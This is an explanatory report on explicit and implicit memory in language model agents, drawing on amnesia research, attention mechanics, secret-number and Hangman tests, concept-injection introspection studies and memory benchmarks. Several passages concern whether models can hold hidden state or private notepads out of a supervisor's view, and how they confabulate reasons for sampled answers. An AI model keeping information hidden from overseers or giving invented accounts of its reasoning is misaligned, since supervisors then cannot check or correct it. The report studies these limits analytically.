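# Explicit and implicit memory in language model agents

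## What explicit and implicit memory mean

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text one small piece (a token) at a time. A language model agent connects such a model to tools, so that its output can run code, search files or send messages, and the model receives the results as new text. An agent's work can go on for hours or months, and it depends on earlier information, such as what a user asked for, which attempts failed and what rules a project follows. An agent's memory is the information it keeps that can affect what it does later.

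Memory is explicit when the agent can state the stored information on request and use it as a premise in reasoning. It is implicit when the information changes the agent's behaviour but the agent cannot state it or reason with it on request. Someone supervising an agent can ask about its explicit memory and correct the answer, but can detect implicit memory only from the agent's behaviour. Both terms come from psychological research on people with impaired memory.

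### The distinction in human memory

In 1953 the neurosurgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from a 27-year-old man, known as H.M., to control his epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. forgot daily events almost as fast as they happened. His intelligence and perception were intact, and he could hold a three-digit number in mind for 15 minutes by rehearsing it, but once something else took his attention he forgot the whole episode. *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009) describes the test that revealed he could still learn a new skill. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a five-pointed star while he could see his hand and the star only in a mirror. He learned to do this over ten trials and kept the skill across three days, but at the end of testing he did not remember having tried it before.

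Researchers once thought motor skill was a special case. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M.* (Squire and Wixted, 2011) reviews the findings that changed this view. Amnesic patients learned to read mirror-reversed words at a normal rate. They also showed priming, naming pictures about 100 milliseconds faster the second time they saw them, whether or not they recognised them. In another experiment, participants had to learn the correct object in each of eight pairs. Healthy volunteers memorised the answers in fewer than 80 trials, while profoundly amnesic patients needed more than 1,000. The patients eventually scored above 90%, but their performance collapsed when the experimenters changed the format of the task.

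On this evidence, neuroscientists divide memory into declarative and nondeclarative kinds. Declarative memory covers events and facts. Its contents are true or false, and a person can compare them with one another and apply them in new situations. Nondeclarative memory covers skills, habits, priming, simple conditioning and some other forms of learning, which show in performance rather than recollection. "Explicit" and "implicit" mean nearly the same as "declarative" and "nondeclarative". *Measures of Memory* (Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork, 1988) notes that a related distinction, between declarative and procedural knowledge, began in artificial intelligence. Psychologists borrowed it and turned it into a theory of separate memory systems.

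*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* objects that H.M. received verbal instructions every time he did the star-tracing task, and used them. His performance therefore combined knowledge from those instructions with whatever he had retained from practice. Milner's finding still holds, because H.M. improved without remembering the practice, but the objection is a reason not to treat "implicit" as another word for "skill". The same is true for agents, which can store a skill as text or code and quote it on request.

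### Direct and indirect tests

Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork sort memory tests by their instructions and by what the experimenter measures. In a direct test, the instructions refer to an earlier event, and the subject has to show knowledge of it, either by recall (producing the items) or by recognition (telling them apart from new ones). In an indirect test, the instructions mention only the current task. The experimenter looks for a change in performance caused by earlier experience, which requires at least two measurements, one with the experience and one without it as a control.

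Roediger (1990), in *Implicit Memory*, uses a 1970 experiment by Warrington and Weiskrantz as the standard illustration. Four amnesic patients and 16 people without brain damage studied a list of words and then took four tests. Two tested memory directly, by asking people to recall the words freely and to pick them out from a mix of old and new words. In the other two, which the experimenters seem to have presented as guessing games, people identified words printed in degraded letters and completed three-letter stems, such as "tab" for "table". The patients did much worse than the others on recall and recognition, but on the guessing games they gained about as much from having studied the words as the others did.

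Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork argue that explicit and implicit memory can each affect both direct and indirect tests, so the type of test doesn't establish which kind of memory it measures. A volunteer completing word stems may notice that the answers come from the earlier list and start recalling it on purpose. Explicit memory then raises the score on an indirect test. Similarly, a recently seen word is easier to take in, and people may treat that ease as a sign that they saw the word earlier. Implicit memory then raises their score on a recognition test, which is a direct test. The evidence for implicit memory is an effect on the indirect test together with failure on the direct one.

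The definitions need one change to fit agents. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork class a general-knowledge question as an indirect test because it does not refer to any event in the subject's past. With an agent, the examiner usually wants to know whether it can supply the information at all, wherever it learned it. For agents, then, the examiner in a direct test asks for the stored information itself, and in an indirect test sets a task on which the information should make a difference, without asking for it.

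### A criterion for agents

Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied the human distinction to language model agents. They argue that agents need episodic memory, which in humans is memory for particular events, and they list five properties it would have. Their working criterion for one of these, explicitness, is that the agent must be able to answer direct queries about the stored information or use it in explicit internal reasoning. The table below shows how they compare four kinds of human and animal memory. Semantic memory is memory for general facts, and working memory holds what a person has in mind at the moment.

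| Kind of memory | Long-term | Explicit | Learned from a single exposure | Specific to one instance | Tied to its context (when, where, why) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Semantic | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Procedural | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Working | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Of the five properties, only explicitness separates semantic from procedural memory. Both kinds of memory build up slowly and last, and neither records a particular occasion. A known fact differs from a habit in that its owner can state it and reason from it.

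Because the criterion uses "or", an agent can meet it with only one of the two abilities. It might recite a rule but fail to draw any consequence from it, or draw the consequence but fail to state the rule when asked. The ability to reason with the information matters because information that works in only one setting is a poor premise, as with the amnesic patients who chose the right object until the format changed. The definition at the start of this section therefore requires both abilities. When an agent has only one, it makes sense to report the two results separately.

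Park (2026), in *Position*, disagrees about current models, arguing that they have no explicit memory at all because they learn the way humans form habits: gradually, by correcting errors, with information spread over a dense network and responses that follow automatically from the prompt. Park considers a model that multiplies 17 by 6 and shows its steps closer to someone operating an abacus by rule than to someone who understands numbers.

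The main question is whether "explicit" describes how information was learned or what its holder can do with it. If it describes how the information was learned, Park's parallels count as evidence. But slow learning alone cannot make a memory implicit, since Pink and colleagues class human semantic memory as explicit without requiring that it form in one exposure. If a model answers a question about a fact and draws further conclusions from it, the fact meets their criterion however the model was trained. Park would reply that the answer is still automatic, but that is a claim about understanding, which no memory test was designed to settle.

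### Access, form and interface

Much of the confusion in the literature on agents arises because authors use "explicit" and "implicit" to mean different things. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) complain that the growing number of loosely defined terms has obscured the subject. They use other names, sorting memory by its physical form into token-level (such as stored text), parametric (in the model's trained weights) and latent (in its internal states).

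Pink and colleagues use "explicit" in what one can call the access sense, since everything turns on whether the agent can get at the information to report it and reason with it. Other authors use the word for the form of storage. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Hippocampus*, define implicit memory as whatever a model holds in its parameters, facts and self-knowledge included, and explicit memory as external storage that a system can query. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit v.s. Implicit Memory*, draw the same line for agents that answer questions about a user, and put it in symbols. Let *S* be the collection of statements about the user, *q* the question, *â* the agent's answer and *g* the model, whose parameters are *θ*. With explicit memory, a search picks out *k* relevant statements and places them in front of the question (‖ means joining texts end to end):

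*â* = *g*(*ŝ*₁ ‖ *ŝ*₂ ‖ … ‖ *ŝ*ₖ ‖ *q*; *θ*)

With implicit memory the model sees the question alone, but further training on *S* has changed its parameters from *θ* to *θ̂*:

*â* = *g*(*q*; *θ̂*)

The formulas locate the information, in the input or in the parameters. They leave open whether the agent can report it.

*Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies memory by its interface instead. A memory is explicit if it is a distinct component with its own read and write operations, and implicit if it is a by-product of the model's ordinary computation. The classification does not depend on how the memory is stored. Titans, a design with a memory module whose parameters keep changing while the model is in use, counts as explicit although its contents are parameters. The KV cache, the key and value vectors that a model keeps for each token it has read,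 counts as implicit, even though a model can often quote the text those vectors came from.

A model that learned in training that Canberra is the capital of Australia can state this fact when asked, and can use it to work out which state a traveller from the capital reaches first on the road to Sydney. The fact is therefore explicit by access. It is implicit by form because it is stored in the parameters, and Jia and colleagues include facts in their definition of implicit memory. Zhoubian and colleagues leave ordinary pretrained parameters out of their survey, but these parameters are not explicit memory in the interface sense because they have no separate operation for reading or writing a single fact.

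From here on, this report uses "explicit" and "implicit" in the access sense. A designer can read form and interface off a diagram of the system, but access has to be tested by experiment. Access determines how much a person can learn about an agent's memory by questioning it. It is a property of the stored item, not of the type of storage. The same set of parameters can hold one fact that the agent readily states and another piece of information that only influences its behavior.

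Distinguishing explicit from implicit memory in an agent does not require a view on whether language models are conscious. In work on humans, explicit memory usually means memory with awareness of remembering, so the question of consciousness is hard to avoid. An access test records only what the agent answers and how the information affects its reasoning. Even with people, success on a direct test does not prove that the person relives the event. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork cite a proposal that an amnesic patient may know his own life story much as he knows general facts. Likewise, an agent's correct answer is evidence that it can access the information, but does not show whether it has any experience of remembering.

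### Four places of storage

An agent can keep information in its context window, in an external store, in a trained module attached to the model, or in the model's own weights.

The context window is the text a model can read while producing its next output. Text is added by users, by tools returning results and by the model. The model can access all of it through the KV cache, without a search, until the text drops out of the window.

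An external store is a set of records outside the model, such as a folder of notes or a database, that the agent or a surrounding program writes to. A record can affect the model's output only after a search finds it and copies it into the context window.

A trained attachment is a small component that developers train while the original model stays fixed. It is either an adapter, which is a set of added weights (usually LoRA), or a KV cache whose vectors are learned through training rather than computed from a text. Once attached, it is used in computing every output, and detaching it removes the information it holds.

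The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model turns input into output. Information gets into them through the original training or through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples or rewards. The model has no index for looking up this information, so it comes out only when an input sets off a computation that produces it.

### One instruction in four places

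Suppose a software team wants its agent to follow the rule "never deploy on a Friday" (deploying means putting a new version of a program into service). For a direct test, someone asks the agent whether there are any days when it must not deploy. For an indirect test, someone gives it a finished change on a Friday, asks it to get the change to customers without mentioning days, and watches whether it deploys. A planning question can test the reasoning half of the definition, such as when a change can go out if it misses Thursday's deadline and nobody works at weekends. An agent that can use the rule as a premise should answer Monday.

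If the rule is in the context window, the agent can easily pass the direct test by quoting it, but may still fail the indirect test. Deep in a long task, the agent may deploy on a Friday even though it has explicit memory of the rule and can repeat it word for word when asked.

When memories are kept in an external store, the agent can use only what its search retrieves. The direct question contains the words "deploy" and "day", so a search will probably find the right note. The request to get a fix to customers may not resemble the note at all, in which case the agent never reads it. If the agent does not search, it fails both tests even though the note is still stored.

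Whether an adapter gives the agent explicit or implicit memory may depend largely on what the team trained it on. After training on documents that state the rule, the agent may be able to state it too. Training on logs of past deployments, none of them on a Friday, may produce only a habit. The agent would then avoid deploying on Fridays but say, when asked, that any day will do, which would be implicit memory. The team can check whether the habit comes from the adapter by detaching it and running the test again.

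Fine-tuning the weights on the same logs could have the same result, but this leaves no separate memory to detach, so the model has to be compared with a copy from before the training. A sentence stored in the weights can also be harder to retrieve than one in a file. The model may complete the sentence in a passage like the one it was trained on, yet fail to produce it in answer to a question.

A correct answer alone does not show that the agent remembers the rule. "Don't deploy on Fridays" is a common saying among programmers, so an agent that never received the team's rule could infer it from general knowledge. It could also guess, and with five working days it would be right one time in five. Warrington and Weiskrantz dealt with the same problem by choosing test words that people could not identify without having studied them. Similarly, an experimenter can ask an identical agent that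 never received the rule, and repeat the experiment with a day that has no such saying, such as Tuesday.

The indirect test also needs controls, because an agent might hold back on Fridays even without the rule, or be slow to deploy on any day. Suppose the agent with the rule holds back on 90% of Fridays and 10% of Wednesdays, and an agent without it holds back on 30% of Fridays and 10% of Wednesdays. The rule accounts for (90 − 10) − (30 − 10) = 60 percentage points.

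Even a clear effect of this kind may come from explicit memory. The agent may have found the rule in its notes and cited it before deciding to wait, much as a volunteer may treat word completion as a recall test. To call the memory implicit, a tester also has to show that the agent fails when asked directly, in several wordings and with a list of rules to choose from, since the agent may fail a single question only because the question was bad. The two tests belong in separate sessions because a question about forbidden days and the agent's reply stay in the context window, where they can influence what the agent does next.

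## Recall from the context window and from unwritten state

An agent can report what is in its context window more easily than anything else it stores. The model accesses this text through attention, an operation that almost every current language model performs many times for each token it produces.

### How attention retrieves text

Suppose the context window contains the rule "never deploy on a Friday" and someone asks, "On which day must you not deploy?" The model represents each token as a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through layers that contain attention heads. A head computes a key and a value from each token's vector. The key determines which later queries the token will match, and the value holds the information that the head can pass on. The model stores both in the KV cache.

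At the end of the question, the head computes a query from the latest token, whose vector by then contains information about what the question asks. It compares the query *q* with the key *k*ₜ of each token *t* in the text by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives a score *q*·*k*ₜ. A high score means a good match. The head turns the scores into weights *w*ₜ that add up to 1, and its output *o* is the average of the values *v*ₜ under these weights:

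*w*ₜ = exp(*q*·*k*ₜ / √*d*) / Σₛ exp(*q*·*k*ₛ / √*d*)

*o* = Σₜ *w*ₜ *v*ₜ

Here *d* is the length of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. The exponential function enlarges the differences between scores, so one good match can get most of the weight. If "Friday" has a scaled score of 6, "deploy" has 2 and 50 other tokens have 0, the weight on "Friday" is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + 50) ≈ 403 / 461, or 88%. The output is then close to a copy of the value stored for "Friday", and later layers turn it into a high probability for "Friday" as the answer. A real model applies the same principle across many heads and layers.

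Written context is the clearest case of explicit memory because the question supplies the query used to retrieve it. A person can ask about any part of the text, in many wordings, without recreating the situation in which the model read it. The model copies the information into the computation that produces the answer, so it can combine that information with other facts and reason from it. The cached keys and values stay the same as the text grows, unless a developer has compressed the cache.

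In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) tested six open models from 2024 on repeating random lists of up to 50 digits from the context window. All six repeated the lists almost perfectly, whereas people manage about seven digits on average.

### Reversed lists, order and long inputs

The same six models did worse when they had to repeat the digits backwards without writing out intermediate steps, and the smaller ones became less accurate beyond 15 to 20 digits. A plausible reason is that ordinary text gives models constant practice at finding the item they have just written and copying the one after it, but little practice at copying the one before it. An agent can avoid the problem by running a line of code, but the result shows that a model can have trouble with an operation on a list even when every item is available to it.

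Another reason the order of events is harder to recall is that a text seldom states it. Usually no sentence in a novel gives the order of two of its passages, so the model has to recover it from their positions. Pink, Vo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* by showing models two passages of 20 or 50 words from a book and asking which had appeared first. The nine books had only recently entered the public domain, so the models were less likely to have trained on them. Without access to the book, every model scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

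The best model reached 95% when its context window held a short excerpt containing both passages. The three models whose context windows could hold excerpts of 10,000 and 20,000 words averaged 79%, 65% and 56% on them. Part of the reason may be that longer text spreads attention over more tokens. In the example above, replacing the 50 other tokens with 5,000 would cut the weight on "Friday" from 88% to 7%, unless the model separated the scores more sharply.

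Other ways of giving the models the book worked less well. Searching it for relevant chunks gave scores of only 55% to 67%, largely because the search did not keep the chunks in order. Fine-tuning on the books brought no improvement. For comparison, 155 people who had finished one of the novels an average of about a week earlier scored 64% on the 50-word passages.

In a follow-up, *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, the same group (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026) put a whole novel in the context window of two Llama 3.1 models. Both models were near chance at judging the order of passages that lay close together, but at least 70% accurate on distant ones. Human readers of the novel showed the same pattern. Shuffling the novel in blocks of four sentences hardly changed the models' accuracy, so they were probably not working out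 the order from the plot.

The researchers traced the answers to a single attention head in each model. This head's values shift along one direction as the text goes on, which amounts to a time stamp. When a question repeats a passage, the head puts much of its attention on the passage's original place in the novel and so copies the time stamp from there. Removing this direction from the head's output lowered accuracy by 10 to 15%, to near chance on average, and amplifying it raised the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9%. A gradual time stamp would also explain why neighbouring passages are hard to order, since their stamps would be nearly the same.

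The cache therefore holds the order of events, but the model can report that order only as accurately as this route recovers it. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest models of late 2026 handle long texts.

### Why a model cannot secretly pick a number

While reading, a model also computes many internal values that no user sees. An agent might seem able to keep a secret in them, for example by silently thinking of a number and revealing it later.

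*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains why an ordinary language model cannot make a free choice without writing it down. The text so far determines the model's internal state, which determines a score for each possible next token. A sampling procedure then picks one token, usually with some randomness, so chance enters only when a new token joins the text. If a user tells the model to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE", every run has the same text after that reply and therefore the same internal state, so different runs cannot be holding different numbers.

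This argument shows only that the state cannot contain a choice that differs between runs with identical text. The state may still contain other unwritten information. For instance, it may favour 7 in every run, or contain some information about text that the model has yet to produce. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to name a particular word of the reply they would give, without any written reasoning, and the models were right between 38% and 60% of the time.

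### The number-guessing test

Researchers can also look for a fixed choice in a model without examining its internals. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a conversation in which the user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it, and the model confirms that it has. The user then asks whether the number is 1. In separate conversations, the user asks about 2, 3 and so on.

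Suppose the model really does fix a number *X* before the question arrives, and answers honestly. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that it picks *i*. It picks exactly one number, so *p*₁ to *p*₁₀ add up to 1. When the user asks about *i*, the model answers "yes" exactly when *X* = *i*. Because the model fixed *X* before the question, the choice of question cannot influence it, and the probability of a "yes" to the question about *i* is simply *p*ᵢ. Adding up over all ten questions gives:

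P(yes | 1) + P(yes | 2) + … + P(yes | 10) = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₁₀ = 1

The model may favour some numbers without changing the sum of its "yes" rates. For example, suppose an agent picks 7 in 60% of games, 3 in 30% and 5 in 10%. With 200 trials for each question, it should say "yes" about 120 times to 7, 60 times to 3, 20 times to 5 and never to the rest. These rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 add up to 1. An agent that has not picked a number, and only judges each guess to be unlikely, will always say "no", so its rates add up to 0.

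Huang and colleagues ran 200 trials per question on 17 models, all from 2024 and 2025. The sums ranged from about 0 to 1.195. Eleven models stayed below 0.05, among them GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and two of the three versions of GPT-4o. Only three came near 1: Llama 3.1 8B (0.98), the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085) and Llama 3.1 405B (1.195). Larger or newer models did not do consistently better. Models said "yes" mostly to 7, which is also the number people tend to name.

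A sum far from 1 shows that the model did not fix a number or did not answer honestly. A sum near 1 is weaker evidence that it did both, because an agent that has picked nothing and says "yes" to each of the ten questions with a probability of 10% also gets a sum of 1. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085 for the numbers 1 to 10, but 2.18 for 1 to 3, 2.025 for 1 to 9 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. A model that fixed a number each time and answered honestly would get 1 in every range, so the result for 1 to 10 was probably a coincidence.

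### Contradictions in the yes-no game

Another test by Huang and colleagues resembles the game Twenty Questions. The model says it has thought of an object, and the user asks up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. A player with a fixed object only has to compare two things each time, but a model without one has to keep each answer consistent with all its earlier ones, which gets harder as the answers accumulate. It may say that the object is heavier than an elephant and later say it is lighter than a cat.

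GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average, and GPT-4o did so in 173 of 200. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models fail mainly because they have no stable hidden object, but their controls only partly support this. When they told GPT-4o which object it had and gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on, it still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games. Many of the contradictions must therefore come from mistakes in comparing objects or using the rankings, which a model can make even when the object is in its context window.

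A third test gives better evidence that writing the secret down helps. The model thinks of four numbers and follows instructions to duplicate, move and discard them. These steps guarantee that the last number left equals one set aside earlier. Models that answered directly reported matching numbers in at most 26% of 150 trials, and most hardly ever did. Among models that write out their reasoning before answering, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 145, but o4-mini in only 54. Once actual numbers appear in the reasoning, the model can look them up through attention like any other text.

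### Hidden reasoning and private notepads

Newer models show the same difference between a claimed choice and a written one. In September 2026, Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. Their later answers were spread over the ten options. When the text named a secret choice, such as option 8, the models assigned it about 99.9% of the answer probability. When asked for the option itself instead of its number, both models named it correctly in all 160 cases.

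The experiment also shows how a model can become committed to an answer it had not already chosen. Shkolnikov let the sampling procedure pick an answer and added it to the conversation. From then on, the models stuck to that answer in about 99% of cases and, when asked for their reasons, gave explanations that fitted it. These explanations could not have been memories of an earlier decision, because no such decision existed.

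Many models now write long reasoning that the user does not see, and they could keep a secret there, but standard chat interfaces discard this reasoning after each turn. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects a game in which the agent has to choose a secret word and the user guesses letters. Suppose the user sees the pattern "_ a _ e", which fits both "cake" and "game", and guesses K. The agent must say yes if the word is "cake" and no if it is "game". An agent that sees only the public conversation has the same input in both cases, so it says yes with the same probability in both and cannot always answer correctly.

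Baldelli and colleagues prove that an agent limited to the public conversation cannot both keep its word secret and guarantee answers that fit one fixed word. The proof assumes that the secret can vary from game to game. A model that learned in training to always choose "cake" could answer consistently without any hidden record, though its opponent would soon learn to guess the word.

To test agents in practice, the researchers stopped each game after four turns and continued it in several separate copies. In one copy they asked the agent to reveal its secret. In the others they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate, using five candidates that fitted the conversation so far. The agent passed if it had not already given the secret away and said yes only to the candidate it revealed. In a second task, the agent played a patient with a hidden illness, as it might to help a medical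 student practise. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs that two of the models passed.

| What the agent keeps between turns | Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | Hangman, Qwen3 235B | Patient, GPT-OSS 120B | Patient, Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 12 | 12 | 26 | 14 |
| Public conversation and a searchable memory (range of four systems) | 6–14 | 2–8 | 2–50 | 6–28 |
| All its hidden reasoning | 82 | 98 | 54 | 82 |
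| A private notepad it rewrites when it chooses | 72 | 78 | 50 | 26 |
| A private notepad that a program has it rewrite every turn | 98 | 100 | 96 | 56 |

The searchable memories helped little because they store what the participants have said, and nobody has said the secret. Keeping all the hidden reasoning worked well in Hangman but took about ten times as much text as a notepad, which usually stayed under 100 tokens. The notepad worked best when the agent did not have to decide when to use it. But another model, Qwen3 32B, passed at most 20% of the patient games with any notepad, and it often revealed the illness.

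The user can't see a private notepad, but for the model it is ordinary text in the context window. Writing a choice in the notepad makes it explicit memory, which a supervisor with access to the notepad can read.

### Detecting concepts placed in the model's activations

In the guessing games, a model fails to report a secret choice because it has none, so the games do not show whether it could report unwritten information that it does hold. To test this, researchers have to change the model's internal state while leaving the text the same.

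Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first released by Anthropic in 2025), tested whether Claude models could detect a concept injected into their activations, the internal numbers a model computes while running. Lindsey recorded a model's activations in response to "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector that roughly represents the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept and reported the detection before using the word. Without this last condition, a model could succeed by noticing that it keeps mentioning dust and inferring the injection from its own output.

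Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, the standard Claude models never reported one. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Some of the failures look like implicit memory, because the concept affected the answer but the model did not report it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, a model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm.

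A further experiment comes closer to memory in the usual sense. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation and then asked the model whether it had meant to say the word. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the "bread" vector to the activations from just before the word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state that the text did not record.

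These results show that a model can sometimes report unwritten information, but not that agents normally store useful information this way, because a researcher inserted the concept and chose its strength. The model may also have invented much of the detail it adds. Lindsey regards as verified only that the model detected and named the concept, and treats its descriptions of how the injection "felt" as possible embellishment.

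### How reliable the reports are

Asking a model a yes-or-no question about whether it detects an injected thought can give misleading results. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more inclined to say yes to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shift towards yes was almost identical for the question about injected thoughts and for such control questions (a correlation of 0.999), so a yes from this model was no evidence of detection. Hahami and colleagues therefore asked which of several sentences contained the injection, because a general leaning towards yes cannot help the model pick out a sentence.

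In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a similar test with ten labelled words. They injected a concept at one word or at none, and the model had to give that word's label or answer "none". Three open models named the right word in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. These rates are favourable because the researchers selected the concepts that the models located best. With no injection, the models correctly answered "none" in 63% to 89% of trials on average, but the result depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly reported an injection in 87% of the trials without one.

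How much one can learn from a model's answer depends on how often it misses injections and how often it raises false alarms. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and a model reports 20% of these and never raises a false alarm. A report then establishes that there was an injection, but a denial only lowers the probability of one from 50% to 44% (0.4 / 0.9). If a model instead reports an injection in most trials without one, a supervisor learns little from either answer.

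Training partly explains the low detection rates. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, the model claimed to detect an injection about 42% of the time, whether or not there was one. Afterwards, it raised no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of moderate-strength injections. When the researchers removed the direction in its activations that leads to refusals, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. They suspect that training models to deny having thoughts suppresses many correct reports.

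Zou and colleagues found a mechanism that fits this account. In their models, one or two attention heads in a later layer help select which word to report, while 32 heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports any word at all. When the researchers reset the middle heads to the state they have without an injection, the model often answered "none" even when the later heads still supplied the location. So information can be present in a model, in a form that could produce the right answer, without reaching its reply.

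Training can improve the reports. Macar and colleagues added a single trained vector to the model, which raised detection of concepts not used in training by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. Hahami and colleagues fine-tuned small models to identify which of ten sentences contained an injection. Averaged over layers and injection strengths, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%.

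They also report that the skill carried over to a task the model had not been trained on, judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The evidence for this is weaker, because the 1B model's best average score rose from 30.2% to only 52.2%, and guessing gives 50%. The model had learned to locate an injection, but on average it did little better than chance at comparing the strength of two, although it reached 100% at the most favourable settings.

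## Recall from external memory stores

An external store can hold far more text than a context window, but the agent can use a stored record only if a search finds it, and the search depends on how the request is worded.

### Writing, searching and answering

Hu and colleagues divide the life of a stored memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. In formation, a program selects information from a conversation or task and turns it into records. In evolution, it merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and discards records of little use. In retrieval, it picks the records that seem relevant to what the agent is doing.

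Systems differ most in what they store. The simplest save every exchange word for word. Mem0 and LangMem use a language model to extract short, separate facts, such as "the user has a tree-nut allergy", and HippoRAG 2 builds a graph that links facts to one another. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BRIDGE, a deliberately simple system that follows the usual steps. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means searching a store and giving the results to a model along with the question.) BRIDGE cuts the conversation into blocks of at most 2,000 tokens, usually at the end of a session. A model writes a note on each block, covering the user's preferences, any changes and the user's exact phrasings, and BRIDGE stores both the note and the original text.

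Next, the program makes the records searchable, usually with BM25, embeddings, or both. BM25 is a standard formula that gives a record a high score if it contains words from the query, especially rare ones. Embeddings are vectors that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. A record's embedding score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the query's, which reaches its maximum of 1 when they point the same way.

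BRIDGE ranks the blocks by both methods and combines the rankings. A block in place *r*₁ by words and place *r*₂ by embeddings gets the score

1 / (60 + *r*₁) + 1 / (60 + *r*₂)

For example, a block ranked first by words and third by embeddings scores 1/61 + 1/63 ≈ 0.032, which beats a block ranked second by words and fiftieth by embeddings, at 1/62 + 1/110 ≈ 0.025. BRIDGE gives the model the ten best blocks in date order, three in their original wording and seven as notes, and the model answers the question from them. When Liu and colleagues left the blocks in order of relevance instead, accuracy on questions about updated facts fell by 7.7 percentage points.

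Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It InMind*, describe this kind of system with two formulas. Let *M* be all the stored memories, *q* the query and *φ* the settings of the search. The search selects a few memories, *M̂*, and the model produces its answer *a* from the query and that selection:

*M̂* = Retrieve(*M*; *q*, *φ*)

*a* = LLM(*q*, *M̂*)

The model appears only in the second formula, so it runs after the search has selected the memories. The model cannot use its knowledge of the world to correct that selection, because the memories that the search left out are not in its input. The design therefore depends on what Li and colleagues call the retrieval hypothesis, the assumption that a score computed from the query will find any memory that the answer needs. The question "What am I allergic to?" fits this assumption well, since it shares a topic and probably a word with the record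 about the allergy.

Because the records are text, a company can also let users read and edit them. *Reglos* (2026) describes a personal assistant that extracts facts, commitments and requests to forget from what each user says. Users can inspect, correct and delete any memory in the app, and undo changes. When a user asks the assistant to forget something, the program marks the matching facts as expired and records the request. It later shows the request to the model with a rule never to rely on that information. Every night it rewrites a profile of the user from the facts that are still current. Li and colleagues call such profiles a standard component of deployed assistants. With these controls, users can see what the assistant has stored, but not which records it will retrieve for a future request.

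### Benchmarks that ask about the past

Developers mostly compare memory systems on three sets of questions. LoCoMo has 1,986 questions, written by people, about ten long conversations. Developers normally use 1,540 of them, according to *Remember Before You're Asked* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Some are about a single fact, such as the week of a speaker's concert in Tokyo. Others require combining facts from several sessions, working out when something happened, or adding general knowledge to what a speaker said. According to *IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), LongMemEval has 500 questions about histories of 115,000 to 1.5 million tokens, and MemoryAgentBench has 2,071 questions from 14 datasets. MemoryAgentBench tests whether an agent can retrieve facts, learn from examples, understand long texts and replace outdated information.

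Recent systems score above 90% on LoCoMo and LongMemEval. *From Memory Access to Evidence Sufficiency* (2026), for example, reports 91.49% and 91.80% for its system, BiDE-Mem. MemoryAgentBench is harder. *Jetriever* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a table of published results in which GPT-5-mini has the highest overall score, 60.6%. It used no memory system and instead read the history in its context window. The worst results are on questions that require replacing an outdated fact and then reasoning from the new one, where no memory system in the paper's tables reaches 10%.

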